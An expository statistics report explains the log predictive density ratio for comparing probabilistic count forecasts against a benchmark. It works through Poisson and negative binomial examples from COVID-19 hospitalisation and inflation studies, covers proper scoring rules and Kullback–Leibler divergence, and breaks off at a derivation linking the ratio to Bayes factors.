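# The log predictive density ratio: comparing probabilistic count forecasts with a benchmark model

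## What is a probabilistic count forecast, and how does the log score grade it?

The log predictive density ratio (LPDR) is a statistic for comparing two forecasting models. Each model assigns a probability to every value a future quantity might take. Once the true value is known, the LPDR is the logarithm of the probability the first model gave that value divided by the probability the second model gave it. The ratio works for many kinds of data, but counts, which are whole numbers from zero upwards such as numbers of patients, sales or deaths, need separate treatment.

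### Forecasting next week's patients

*Predicting COVID-19 hospitalisation using a mixture of Bayesian predictive syntheses* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2023) applied the ratio to weekly counts of COVID-19 inpatients in Japan's 47 prefectures. The beds set aside for these patients were limited and varied in number between prefectures, so a national forecast would have been of little use for allocating them. Each prefecture is a *unit*, meaning one series of counts with its own forecast.

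Suppose that on 30 March 2022, officials in a small prefecture have the count for every week up to that date and want to forecast the count for 6 April. The *forecast origin*, written $t$, is the last date whose data the forecast may use, here 30 March. The *horizon*, written $s$, is the number of time steps from the origin to the date being forecast. It is 1 for 6 April and would be 3 for 20 April. The time step is the spacing of the data, here one week, but it can be shorter. Kobayashi and colleagues also forecast daily figures for 17 Korean regions, with horizons of one, three and seven days, and Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, forecast the daily sales of supermarket items up to 14 days ahead.

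One possible answer to the officials is "20 patients". That is a point forecast, and if the prefecture has 34 beds it leaves out what they most need to know, which is the chance of 35 patients or more. A probabilistic forecast supplies it. It consists of a probability for 0 patients, for 1, for 2 and so on without end, all adding up to one. This set of probabilities is the *predictive distribution*. For unit $i$ the usual notation is

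$$p(y_{i,t+s} \mid y_{i,1:t}),$$

the probability of the count $y$ at date $t+s$, given the unit's counts from date 1 to date $t$. The *predictive probability* is the one number in this set that belongs to the count that then occurs.

Forecasts of this kind are routine in several fields. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery give meteorology and the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report as examples.

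### Poisson and negative binomial forecasts

Most count models build their predictive distributions from one of two formulas. The simpler is the Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the mean $\mu$:

$$P(y) = \frac{\mu^{y} e^{-\mu}}{y!}, \qquad y = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

A Poisson distribution's variance always equals its mean. If the forecast for the imaginary prefecture is Poisson with mean 20, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the chance of 35 or more patients is 0.15 per cent.

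Real counts often scatter more widely. Patients infect one another and arrive in clusters, and the forecaster is unsure of the mean in the first place. *Overdispersion* is the name for a variance larger than the mean, and the standard remedy is the negative binomial distribution. Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried (2017), in *tscount*, a guide to their software package for count series, write it in terms of the mean $\mu$ and a second parameter, here $k$:

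$$P(y) = \frac{\Gamma(y+k)}{\Gamma(k)\, y!} \left(\frac{k}{k+\mu}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{\mu}{k+\mu}\right)^{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. R Documentation's *The Negative Binomial Distribution*, the manual page for the statistical language R, calls $k$ the *size*. It also explains that the formula comes from drawing a mean from a gamma distribution and then drawing a Poisson count with that mean. With a mean of 20 and a size of 5, the variance is 20 + 400/5 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10, and the chance of 35 or more patients rises to 8.7 per cent. An official with 34 beds would plan differently on the two forecasts, although both have a mean of 20.

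A larger $k$ means less spread, even though Liboschik and colleagues and the R manual both call $k$ a "dispersion parameter". As $k$ grows, the term $\mu^2/k$ shrinks toward zero and the negative binomial approaches the Poisson.

Overdispersion in a forecast should be judged by the scatter that remains around the forecast mean. Comparing the mean and variance of the raw series can mislead, because a model may be able to predict part of that variance. In Berry and West's study of pasta sales in one American supermarket, the best-selling spaghetti sold 9.6 packets a day on average, with a variance of 30.2. A negative binomial with those two values would have a size of about 4.5, but part of the variance comes from weekdays and price changes, which can be predicted. Berry and West's first model had weekday and price effects and a separate component for days without sales, but its intervals for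 this spaghetti were still too narrow. After they added a random daily disturbance, the intervals contained about the right share of days. The first model did not need this addition for a slow-selling spaghetti with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.8. Its intervals for that product were if anything a little wide, with the 50 per cent intervals containing about 57 per cent of days.

Both formulas above are *probability mass functions*, which give probabilities and so never exceed 1. A continuous quantity such as temperature has a *probability density* instead, whose height is probability per unit of measurement. That height can be well above 1, because only areas under the curve are probabilities. Much of the literature on counts, including the papers by Kobayashi and colleagues and by Liboschik and colleagues, loosely uses "density" for mass functions too, and the ratio's name follows this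 usage. R's negative binomial "density" function is also a mass function, so it returns zero, with a warning, for 20.5 patients.

### Testing on data the model has not used

A model can fit past data very well and still forecast badly, so the predictive probabilities used in a comparison should come from an *out-of-sample* test, in which each forecast is graded on data that come after those used to fit the model. The usual design for time series is the *expanding window*, in which one fits the model to all the data up to the first origin, forecasts $s$ steps ahead, moves the origin forward one step, refits the model with the new count included, and forecasts again.

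Kobayashi and colleagues did this with the Japanese data. They first fitted four fairly simple models to the opening 50 weeks, up to 14 April 2021. They then used the next 50 weeks, up to 30 March 2022, to train the models that combine the four models' forecasts. For the test, they forecast 6 April from the data up to 30 March, then 13 April from the data up to 6 April, and so on to 23 November, which makes 34 one-week forecasts for each prefecture. A longer horizon gives slightly fewer forecasts, because the last origin must be $s$ steps before the end of the data. At three weeks ahead, the same test period would give 32.

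Why go to the trouble of refitting so often? One could fit the model once and forecast everything from a single origin. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, gives the reason against it: a series may contain an outlier or a sudden shift in level, and a poor model can beat a better one on the strength of that accident alone. Many origins dilute the accident. (A variant, the sliding window, drops the oldest observation each time it adds a new one, so that the training data keep the same length.)

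The rule against later data applies not only to the counts but also to any other variables a model uses, whose values must be available at the origin. Several of the models in the Japanese study use the number of infected people, but with a seven-day lag, so the figure needed for next week's forecast is already known. The rule also applies to settings that the analyst picks by hand. Berry and West chose the strength of their random disturbance by trying values on the first year of sales, and reserved the following year for the forecasts.

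Software does not enforce any of this. Liboschik and colleagues present their assessment tools in a form that uses the same observations to fit and grade the model. They remark that the out-of-sample version is straightforward, and it is, but the user has to set it up.

### The log score

On 6 April the count arrives. The *log score* of a forecast is the natural logarithm of its predictive probability:

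$$\text{log score} = \ln p(y_{i,t+s} \mid y_{i,1:t}),$$

with the count that occurred in the place of $y_{i,t+s}$. Higher is better. A forecast that gave the outcome a probability of 1 scores 0, the maximum for a count, and every other forecast has a negative score. A forecast that gave the outcome a probability of zero scores minus infinity. The unit is the *nat*; a score one nat lower means a probability smaller by a factor of about 2.72.

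Here is how the log score would grade the two forecasts for the imaginary prefecture, the Poisson with mean 20 and the negative binomial with mean 20 and size 5, for three possible counts.

| Patients on 6 April | Error of the point forecast "20" | Poisson probability | Poisson log score | Negative binomial probability | Negative binomial log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.0058 | −5.15 | 0.0344 | −3.37 |
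| 20 | 0 | 0.0888 | −2.42 | 0.0392 | −3.24 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.0007 | −7.29 | 0.0107 | −4.54 |

The Poisson forecast concentrates its probability near 20, so it scores better than the negative binomial if the count is close to 20, but very poorly if the count is 10 or 35. The negative binomial spreads its probability more widely, so its scores vary much less.

The second column shows why the error of a point forecast cannot distinguish these two distributions. Both have mean 20, so both get the same error whatever happens, even though the difference between them matters to someone with 34 beds. A distribution also has no single natural point forecast. Berry and West stress that the choice depends on the penalty for being wrong: the mean is best under squared error, the median under absolute error, and some other quantile if running short costs more than overstocking. With low counts, the best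 point forecast can be absurd. Their slow-selling spaghetti had no sales on 52 per cent of days, so the constant forecast with the smallest average absolute error is zero, even though the product sells on nearly half of all days. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, considers such absolute-error measures inherently unsuitable for count data.

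The log score uses the logarithm of the predictive probability because the raw probability rewards exaggeration. If the true chance of an empty ward next week is 20 per cent, a forecaster who reports 20 per cent will have an average raw score of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, while one who reports that an empty ward is impossible will average 0.80. Under the log score, the truthful report averages 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 = −0.50, while a report of 10 per cent averages −0.54 and one of 40 per cent −0.59. A report of zero does worst, because the ward will eventually be empty and the score will then be minus infinity.

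A score with this property is *proper*. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as follows. Let $S(P, Q)$ be the average score of the forecast $P$ when the outcomes in fact follow the distribution $Q$. The score is proper if

$$S(Q, Q) \ge S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

so that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if only the true distribution reaches that maximum. The stronger condition is the useful one for comparing whole distributions. Squared error around the mean is proper, but any distribution with the right mean ties for first place, as the Poisson and the negative binomial would here if the true mean were 20. The log score is strictly proper.

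Under a proper score, the true distribution does best only on average, so a bad forecast can outscore it by luck in any single week. The log score depends only on the probability assigned to the count that occurred. Other proper scores, such as the ranked probability score, also give credit for probability placed on nearby counts.

Gneiting and Raftery credit the logarithmic score to I. J. Good, whose 1952 paper *Rational Decisions* began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in 1951. Good wanted to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and he noted a connection with information theory.

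The sign of a published log score is worth checking before using it, because conventions differ. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, as in the table above, but many papers and software packages report the negative of the log score, so that lower is better. R Documentation's *Predictive Model Assessment with Proper Scoring Rules*, the manual page for the tscount package's scoring function, describes its scores as penalties to minimise, and *prediction scores*, the guide to another R package, puts the same minus sign in front of the logarithm. Both would give the negative binomial's −4.54 for a count of 35 as 4.54. The tscount function also returns the average over all dates unless the user asks for individual scores.

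## How is the log predictive density ratio defined, and what does its sign mean?

Suppose that two models forecast the same count from the same origin. One is the *benchmark*, $B$, against which all other models are compared, and the other is a *rival*, $R$. For unit $i$, forecast origin $t$ and horizon $s$, the log predictive density ratio is

$$\text{LPDR}^{(s)}_{i,t}(R,B) = \ln \frac{p_R(y_{i,t+s} \mid y_{i,1:t})}{p_B(y_{i,t+s} \mid y_{i,1:t})}.$$

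Both probabilities belong to the same number, the count that occurred. The logarithm of a quotient is the difference between two logarithms, so the ratio is simply the rival's log score minus the benchmark's:

$$\text{LPDR}^{(s)}_{i,t}(R,B) = \ln p_R(y_{i,t+s} \mid y_{i,1:t}) - \ln p_B(y_{i,t+s} \mid y_{i,1:t}).$$

The two models only need to forecast the same count and assign a probability to each of its possible values. One could be a regression on infection numbers, and the other a rule that predicts last week's figure with some spread around it.

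A positive ratio means that the rival gave the outcome a higher probability than the benchmark did. A negative ratio means the reverse, and at zero the two probabilities were equal. If the models change places, the ratio keeps its size and changes its sign:

$$\text{LPDR}(R,B) = -\text{LPDR}(B,R).$$

A sign therefore has no meaning until one knows which model is in the denominator.

The size of the LPDR is easiest to interpret after taking the exponential, because $e^{\text{LPDR}}$ is the probability the rival gave to the observed outcome divided by the probability the benchmark gave it. An LPDR of 0.69 means the rival gave the outcome twice as much probability, 2.30 means ten times as much, and −2.30 means a tenth as much. Near zero, the LPDR is roughly the proportional difference, so 0.05 means about 5 per cent more. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a rival that gave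 the outcome 50 per cent against the benchmark's 5 per cent gets 2.30, and so does one that gave it 0.5 per cent against 0.05 per cent.

The ratio is minus infinity if only the rival model gave the outcome a probability of zero, and plus infinity if only the benchmark did. If both did, the ratio is undefined.

### An ordinary week and a surge

Two forecasts of the number of patients in a small prefecture next week both have a mean of 10. The benchmark forecast is Poisson, so its variance is also 10. The other is negative binomial with size 5, so its variance is 10 + 100/5 = 30, three times the benchmark's.

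In an ordinary week, 12 patients might be in hospital. The two predictive probabilities are

$$p_B(12) = \frac{10^{12} e^{-10}}{12!} = 0.0948, \qquad p_R(12) = \binom{16}{4}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{5}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{12} = 0.0577.$$

When the size is a whole number, the gamma functions in the negative binomial formula reduce to a binomial coefficient, here 1,820. The log scores are −2.356 for the benchmark and −2.852 for the rival, so the log ratio is −2.852 + 2.356 = −0.50. The benchmark gave the outcome 1.64 times as much probability as the rival.

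Now suppose a surge brings the count to 25. The benchmark's probability for that count is 0.0000293 and the rival's is 0.00387. The log scores are −10.439 and −5.554, so the ratio is +4.88, which means the rival assigned the outcome 132 times as much probability as the benchmark did.

The rival's gain from one surge week offsets its losses from nearly ten ordinary weeks. After one week with 25 patients and nine weeks with 12, the rival is still 0.42 nats ahead. A tenth week with 12 patients puts the benchmark ahead by 0.07 nats.

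Here are the same two forecasts at a wider range of counts.

| Count | Benchmark's log score | Rival's log score | LPDR | Rival's probability as a multiple of the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.000 | −5.493 | +4.51 | 91 |
| 5 | −3.275 | −2.684 | +0.59 | 1.8 |
| 10 | −2.079 | −2.639 | −0.56 | 0.57 |
| 12 | −2.356 | −2.852 | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| 15 | −3.360 | −3.312 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| 20 | −6.284 | −4.331 | +1.95 | 7.0 |
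| 25 | −10.439 | −5.554 | +4.88 | 132 |

The Poisson benchmark gives a higher probability than the negative binomial rival to every count from 7 to 14, but its advantage in log probability never exceeds 0.56. The rival gives a higher probability to all other counts, and its advantage grows without limit as counts get larger. The number of weeks in which each model does better is therefore a poor substitute for the ratio. Even if the counts came from the rival's distribution, 52 per cent of them would lie between 7 and 14, so the benchmark would do better in more than half of the weeks.

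### Where the name comes from

The name comes from Bayesian work on economic time series. Later papers usually cite *Bayesian Analysis of Latent Threshold Dynamic Models* (Nakajima and West, 2013), which is about models whose time-varying coefficients can drop to exactly zero. The practice seems to be older than the name, because *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025), a paper on exchange rates, instead credits a 2010 article by Geweke and Amisano.

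*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (McAlinn and West, 2017) used the ratio to test a new way of combining forecasts, and papers that build on that method have kept the ratio. *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues, 2018) applied the ratio to several economic series at once. *Large-Scale Dynamic Predictive Regressions* (Bianchi and McAlinn, 2018) used it as the main measure of accuracy for US inflation and stock returns. The COVID-19 study by Kobayashi and colleagues extended the method to counts.

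McAlinn and West use "LPDR" for a running total over time. Kobayashi and colleagues later used it for a single forecast and called a sum over prefectures the "total LPDR". This report uses the terms as Kobayashi and colleagues do.

### Reading the signs in a study of US inflation

McAlinn and West forecast US inflation in each of the 100 quarters from 1990 through 2014. Inflation is continuous, so their ratios compare densities. The height of a density depends on the unit of measurement, but changing the unit multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

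Their method, Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS), takes the forecasts of several models as inputs to a regression whose weights change over time. Here it combined four models. Two used only past inflation, over one quarter (M1) or three (M3). The other two added interest rates and unemployment, again over one quarter (M4) or three (M2). BPS was compared with each of the four models alone and with several other ways of combining them. One was Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted so far. Two others weighted the models equally. The linear pool averages their densities, and the logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of those densities. McAlinn and West report no ratio for another method, DeCo, because it has no formula for its predictive density.

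One quarter ahead, all seven rivals with a reported ratio had negative totals, from −7.86 for the logarithmic pool to −22.71 for M4. McAlinn and West put the new method, BPS, in the denominator, so negative totals favour BPS. Assuming that a positive ratio favours the new method would reverse the conclusion. The totals are sums over 100 quarters, so the quarterly margins are much smaller. The logarithmic pool's total of −7.86 averages −0.079 a quarter, which means that BPS gave the outcome about 8 per cent more density than the pool in a typical quarter. Against M4 the figure is about 25 per cent.

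Four quarters ahead, the same seven rivals had positive totals, from +60.08 to +85.50, so BPS scored worse than all of them. Yet its average squared error was 0.4001, lower than the best rival's 0.4156. Its forecasts were better centred, but its predictive distributions were too narrow, like those of the Poisson benchmark in the surge week. McAlinn and West had fitted BPS to one-quarter-ahead forecasts and then extrapolated it to a full year, which did not account for the extra uncertainty of the longer horizon.

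They also fitted a second version, BPS(4), directly to the four-quarter horizon. Its inputs are the forecasts the four models made four quarters earlier, so its weights and spread reflect errors at that horizon. With BPS(4) in the denominator, all seven totals were negative again.

The effect of spread is even clearer in the two equal-weight pools. Their squared errors four quarters ahead were identical to four decimal places, but the linear pool's total was about 17 nats higher. A linear pool is wider because its variance includes the variation between the models' means as well as the models' own variances.

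### Changing the benchmark

The four-quarter results come with two different benchmarks, so they can be used to check a useful property of the ratio. Let $C$ be a new benchmark. Then

$$\text{LPDR}(R,C) = \text{LPDR}(R,B) - \text{LPDR}(C,B),$$

because the old benchmark's log score appears in both terms on the right and cancels. The last term does not involve the rival. A change of benchmark therefore moves every rival's total by the same amount.

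In the table below, the squared errors and the first seven totals under BPS and BPS(4) come from McAlinn and West. The other totals follow from theirs by subtraction, including the whole last column, which uses M3 as the benchmark.

| Model, four quarters ahead | Squared error | Total LPDR, benchmark BPS | Total LPDR, benchmark BPS(4) | Total LPDR, benchmark M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.4227 | +71.43 | −94.56 | +11.35 |
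| M2 | 0.4156 | +68.16 | −97.82 | +8.08 |
| M3 | 0.4208 | +60.08 | −105.90 | 0 |
| M4 | 0.4880 | +67.46 | −98.53 | +7.38 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.4882 | +65.65 | −100.33 | +5.57 |
| Linear pool | 0.4275 | +85.50 | −80.48 | +25.42 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.4275 | +68.23 | −97.75 | +8.15 |
| BPS | 0.4001 | 0 | −165.98 | −60.08 |
| BPS(4) | 0.3686 | +165.98 | 0 | +105.90 |

Every total is 165.98 or 165.99 lower in the BPS(4) column than in the BPS column, with the last digit varying because of rounding. The total log predictive density of BPS(4) is higher than that of BPS by this amount. The difference averages 1.66 per quarter, which corresponds to a density ratio of more than five.

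The ranking and the gaps between models are the same in all three columns, with BPS(4) first, the linear pool second and BPS last. One can therefore compare two models without using either as the benchmark. For example, M1's total is 3.27 above M2's in the first column, so it would be +3.27 if M2 were the benchmark.

All of this requires every model to have a score for the same set of forecasts. If a model is missing for some dates, its total covers a different set from the others', so subtracting one total from another no longer compares the two models directly. The gaps can be large in surveys of human forecasters. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) studies the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasts. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since the survey began, but more than half do not respond regularly, and many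 are absent for long stretches. To compare two of them, one would have to use only the rounds that both answered.

### Choosing a benchmark

The choice of benchmark matters even though it never changes the ranking, because it affects the sign of the ratio, which readers look at.

A positive ratio is weak evidence of a good forecast if the benchmark is poor. In the inflation study, M3 had the worst log scores of the seven rivals four quarters ahead, so the other six all have positive totals when M3 is the benchmark. Yet M3 looks like a sensible choice, because it is a plain regression on the last three quarters of inflation and its squared error is among the smaller ones. A paper that reported only the totals against M3 could present almost any of these models as an improvement. A negative ratio against a weak benchmark is more informative, since it shows that the rival's forecasts scored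 worse than those of a poor model.

The reverse is true of a strong benchmark. A positive ratio is a real achievement, but a negative one doesn't show whether the rival is poor or merely second best. For example, the linear pool has a ratio of −80.48 against BPS(4), although it did better than every model except BPS(4).

A simple benchmark can be a strong one. Johnson and colleagues compare their method with an equal-weight average of whatever forecasts the survey has received, and they note that this average is often hard to beat in practice. Bianchi and McAlinn also found the equal-weight linear pool a challenging benchmark for stock returns, though their own method beat it. A simple benchmark also helps readers, who probably know roughly how good it is.

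The equal-weight average has a flaw as a benchmark when its membership changes. Johnson and colleagues explain that the combined spread can jump just because a forecaster with an unusually wide distribution joins or leaves. A rival's ratio can then rise or fall from one quarter to the next even though neither the rival nor the economy has changed.

Authors who propose a new model often make it the benchmark, as McAlinn and West, McAlinn and colleagues, and Kobayashi and colleagues did. A column of negative numbers then shows that the new model beat every alternative. Whether it was worth the extra effort depends on its margin over the best simple alternative, which in such a table is the rival with the highest total, the one closest to zero. One quarter ahead in the inflation study, this was the logarithmic pool at −7.86.

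For counts, the benchmark must also give every possible count a probability above zero. A forecast based only on the frequencies of past counts fails this requirement because it gives zero probability to any count that has not yet occurred. When such a count first occurs, the ratio becomes plus infinity for every rival forecast that gave it a positive probability, and the comparison is no longer useful.

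### Finding the model in the denominator

McAlinn and West put their own model in the denominator of the log predictive density ratio, as do Kobayashi and colleagues, who add that a value below zero favours their model.

*Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* (2020) uses the log predictive density ratio to compare two ways of forecasting network flows, which are counts. The older approach, a set of separate Poisson models, is in the numerator, and a new joint model is in the denominator. The printed formula adds up the ratios of the predictive probabilities without taking logarithms. That sum can't be negative, but the reported total is negative and keeps falling, so a logarithm must be missing from the formula. With the logarithm restored, the falling total favours the joint model, which is also the paper's interpretation.

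*Dynamic Ordering Learning in Multivariate Forecasting* (2021) has a different slip. It defines the LPDR as the sum of one model's log densities divided by the sum of the benchmark's, and treats any value above zero as favoring the model. For counts, both sums are negative, so the ratio is positive whichever model forecasts better. In the example with 12 and 25 patients, the rival's log scores add up to −8.41 and the benchmark's to −12.80. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.66, and dividing the second by the first gives 1.52. Subtracting the benchmark's sum from the rival's gives +4.39, and a value above zero then correctly favors the rival.

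If a paper gives no formula, the layout of its results usually identifies the benchmark. In a table, the benchmark has a dash or a zero in place of a ratio, and in a chart of running totals it is the flat line at zero. Squared errors are not a reliable check on the sign, since they gave the wrong answer for BPS four quarters ahead. If the paper reports separate log scores, the rival's score minus the benchmark's is positive when the rival did better. The subtraction is reversed if lower scores are better.

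## What does a positive ratio say about the two models?

A positive ratio in one week means only that the rival gave that week's count more probability. To learn about the models themselves, one has to work out what the ratio would average over all the counts that could have occurred. Let $Q$ be the true distribution of the next count, given everything known at the forecast origin, and let $q(y)$ be its probabilities. Nobody knows $Q$ in practice, but the algebra does not need its values. The expected ratio weights each possible ratio by its true probability, and putting $q(y)$ above and below the line inside the logarithm splits it into two sums:

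$$E_Q[\text{LPDR}(R,B)] = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{p_R(y)}{p_B(y)} = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p_B(y)} - \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

Each sum on the right is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log score a forecaster loses by using a model in place of the true distribution. With $D(Q \| P)$ for the divergence of model $P$ from the truth $Q$,

$$E_Q[\text{LPDR}(R,B)] = D(Q \| B) - D(Q \| R).$$

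The expected ratio is the benchmark's loss minus the rival's. It is positive when the rival is closer to the truth, as measured by this divergence. In *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?*, Cheng and Toda (2026) derive the same kind of identity for models of people's earnings, provided the divergences are finite. For counts, a divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a count that can occur.

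### Poisson 10 against Poisson 15

Suppose the true distribution of next week's patients is Poisson with mean 12. The benchmark is Poisson with mean 10 and the rival is Poisson with mean 15, so both are wrong. For two Poisson distributions the divergence has a short formula,

$$D(\text{Poisson } \lambda \,\|\, \text{Poisson } \mu) = \lambda \ln\frac{\lambda}{\mu} - \lambda + \mu,$$

which gives 12 ln(12/10) − 2 = 0.188 for the benchmark and 12 ln(12/15) + 3 = 0.322 for the rival. The expected ratio is 0.188 − 0.322 = −0.134 nats a week, in the benchmark's favour.

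In any one week, though, the ratio depends on the count:

$$\text{LPDR} = y \ln 1.5 - 5 = 0.405\,y - 5.$$

The log ratio is positive for every count from 13 upwards. A Poisson count with mean 12 reaches 13 or more about 42 per cent of the time, so the worse model scores higher in about two weeks out of five. Over 100 weeks, its total score would still be higher about one time in six.

The divergence is larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate of the same size. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 14.25 would tie with the benchmark, so here an overestimate of 2.25 patients gives the same divergence as an underestimate of 2.

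A worse model can even score better in most short comparisons. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) gives an example with a different proper score, for forecasts of a single percentile. The data came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the wrong model had a standard deviation of 0.85. In 100,000 simulated test sets, the wrong model had the better average rank for the 99th percentile when each set held 4 or 28 observations, and the true model did only when each held 100. The wrong model's percentile is too low, so it gets a slightly smaller penalty than the true model on nearly every observation and a heavy one on the rare observation above that percentile. Many short test sets contain no such observation.

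### Why the log score is proper

The formula for the expected ratio also gives a proof that the log score is proper. If the rival is the true distribution, then $D(Q \| R) = 0$ and the expected ratio is $D(Q \| B)$. The log score is proper if this is never negative for any benchmark.

The proof uses the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Taking $x = p_B(y)/q(y)$ and summing over the counts that can occur,

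$$-D(Q \| B) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{p_B(y)}{q(y)} \le \sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{p_B(y)}{q(y)} - 1\right) = \sum_y p_B(y) - 1 \le 0.$$

Hence $D(Q \| B) \ge 0$, which is Gibbs' inequality. Equality requires $p_B(y) = q(y)$ at every count that can occur, so the log score is strictly proper. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) uses Gibbs' inequality to prove this result for all discrete distributions, including those with infinitely many possible values. Strictness requires the true distribution's expected log score to be finite, which holds for any count distribution with a finite mean.

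The guarantee applies to the true distribution, and a model of the right form can still have the wrong parameters. A forecaster who correctly assumes a Poisson distribution but estimates its mean from 20 weeks of data will get the mean slightly wrong, and a different model may happen to be closer to the true distribution.

### A better model can still be a bad one

The expected ratio is a difference between two divergences, so it can be the same whether both models are nearly right or both are badly wrong. The table shows six forecasts of the Poisson count with mean 12. The last column gives the expected squared error of each forecast's mean as a point forecast.

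| Forecast | Divergence from the truth | Expected log score | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 12 (the truth) | 0 | −2.654 | 12 |
| Poisson, mean 10 | 0.188 | −2.842 | 16 |
| Negative binomial, mean 12, size 5 | 0.259 | −2.914 | 12 |
| Poisson, mean 15 | 0.322 | −2.976 | 21 |
| Poisson, mean 5 | 3.506 | −6.160 | 61 |
| Poisson, mean 3 | 7.636 | −10.290 | 93 |

If the benchmark had a mean of 3 and the rival a mean of 5, the expected ratio would be +4.13 a week, about 30 times the gap between the Poisson forecasts with means 10 and 15. Yet an official who relied on the higher-scoring rival would put the chance of 13 or more patients at 0.2 per cent, when it is really 42 per cent.

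The scores alone are not enough to estimate a model's divergence from the truth, which is the truth's expected log score minus the model's own. Test data give an estimate of the model's score, but with real data the truth's score (−2.654 here) is unknown. It cancels in the ratio, so one can estimate the difference between two divergences without knowing either. Judging a model by itself requires another kind of check. For instance, Kobayashi and colleagues also report how many of the counts fell inside each model's 95 per cent prediction intervals.

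In applied work it is safest to assume that every candidate model is wrong. *Financial density forecasts* (2018) compares financial forecasting methods on that assumption, and uses the highest total log score as a sign of which method is nearest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

One wrong model can beat another by a large margin. Cheng and Toda fitted eight models to 28,422 observations of the earnings of 4,683 American men. Four of the models let temporary shocks to earnings follow a mixture of normal distributions, while the other four used a single normal distribution. Using the mixture raised the log-likelihood, which is the log score on the data used for fitting, by more than 1,500 nats in every case, though 1,500 nats is only about 0.05 per observation. The improved models still failed to reproduce features of the data, including how extreme some changes in earnings are.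 Cheng and Toda say that all their models are misspecified and that the one with the highest likelihood need not be correct.

Which model is "closer to the truth" also depends on the score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. In the table, for example, the negative binomial has exactly the right mean but too much spread, while the Poisson with mean 10 has the wrong mean but roughly the right spread. The negative binomial has the lower squared error, 12 against 16, but the Poisson has the better log score by 0.07 nats a week. More data would only make both rankings more certain.

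### The only proper score of its kind

What singles out the log score among the proper ones? It is *local*, which means that it uses only the probability given to the count that occurred. The usual reference for the answer is Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a paper on the design of experiments. As Gneiting and Raftery state Bernardo's result, every proper local score that meets certain regularity conditions has the form

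$$S(P, y) = a \ln p(y) + f(y),$$

where $a$ is a constant that is not negative and $f$ does not depend on the forecast. If $a$ is zero, the score ignores the forecast altogether. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, give the version for discrete outcomes, in which $a$ is positive and there must be more than two possible outcomes.

The logarithmic form follows from requiring a proper score that depends only on the probability given to the observed outcome. Let $s_y(p)$ be the score for giving probability $p$ to the outcome $y$. If the score is proper, the truthful report $p = q$ must maximise $\sum_y q(y)\, s_y(p(y))$ among all probabilities that add up to one. Moving a little probability from one outcome to another therefore cannot raise the expected score, so $q(y)\, s_y'(q(y))$ must be the same for every outcome. With three or more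 outcomes, we can hold the first outcome's probability fixed while changing the second's, adjusting a third to keep the total at one. The first outcome's product stays fixed, so the second's must too. Hence $s_y'(p) = a/p$ for some constant $a$, and $s_y(p)$ is $a \ln p$ plus a constant.

When a forecast has only two possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. Every score for a yes-or-no forecast is therefore local, including squared error. Counts have infinitely many possible values, so they meet the condition of having more than two outcomes.

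The argument assumes that the score changes smoothly with the probability. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) proves that this assumption is unnecessary, and credits the smooth version of the theorem to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

Both models are scored on the same count, so the theorem's $f(y)$ term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving $a$ times the LPDR. Changing $a$ changes only the unit. Apart from the choice of unit, the LPDR is therefore the only proper comparison based solely on the two predictive probabilities. The raw difference $p_R(y) - p_B(y)$ is also local, but the raw probability is not a proper score.

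Dawid and colleagues relax locality slightly by constructing proper scores for counts that also use the probabilities of the values one below and one above the observed count. These scores depend only on ratios such as $p(y+1)/p(y)$, so unlike the log score, they work even when a model gives its probabilities only up to an unknown common factor. Whether a comparison should ignore near misses at all is disputed, and the theorem does not settle it.

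### One-step ratios add up to a Bayes factor

A *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the probabilities of all the data under two models. It is the standard Bayesian tool for comparing models because it is the factor by which the data change the odds between them. If the two models were equally credible beforehand and the Bayes factor is 10, the odds afterwards are 10 to 1.

The link with the LPDR is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a series of counts is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For a test period of $n$ dates after date $T$,

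$$p(y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+n} \mid y_{1:T}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(y_{T+j} \mid y_{1:T+j-1}).$$

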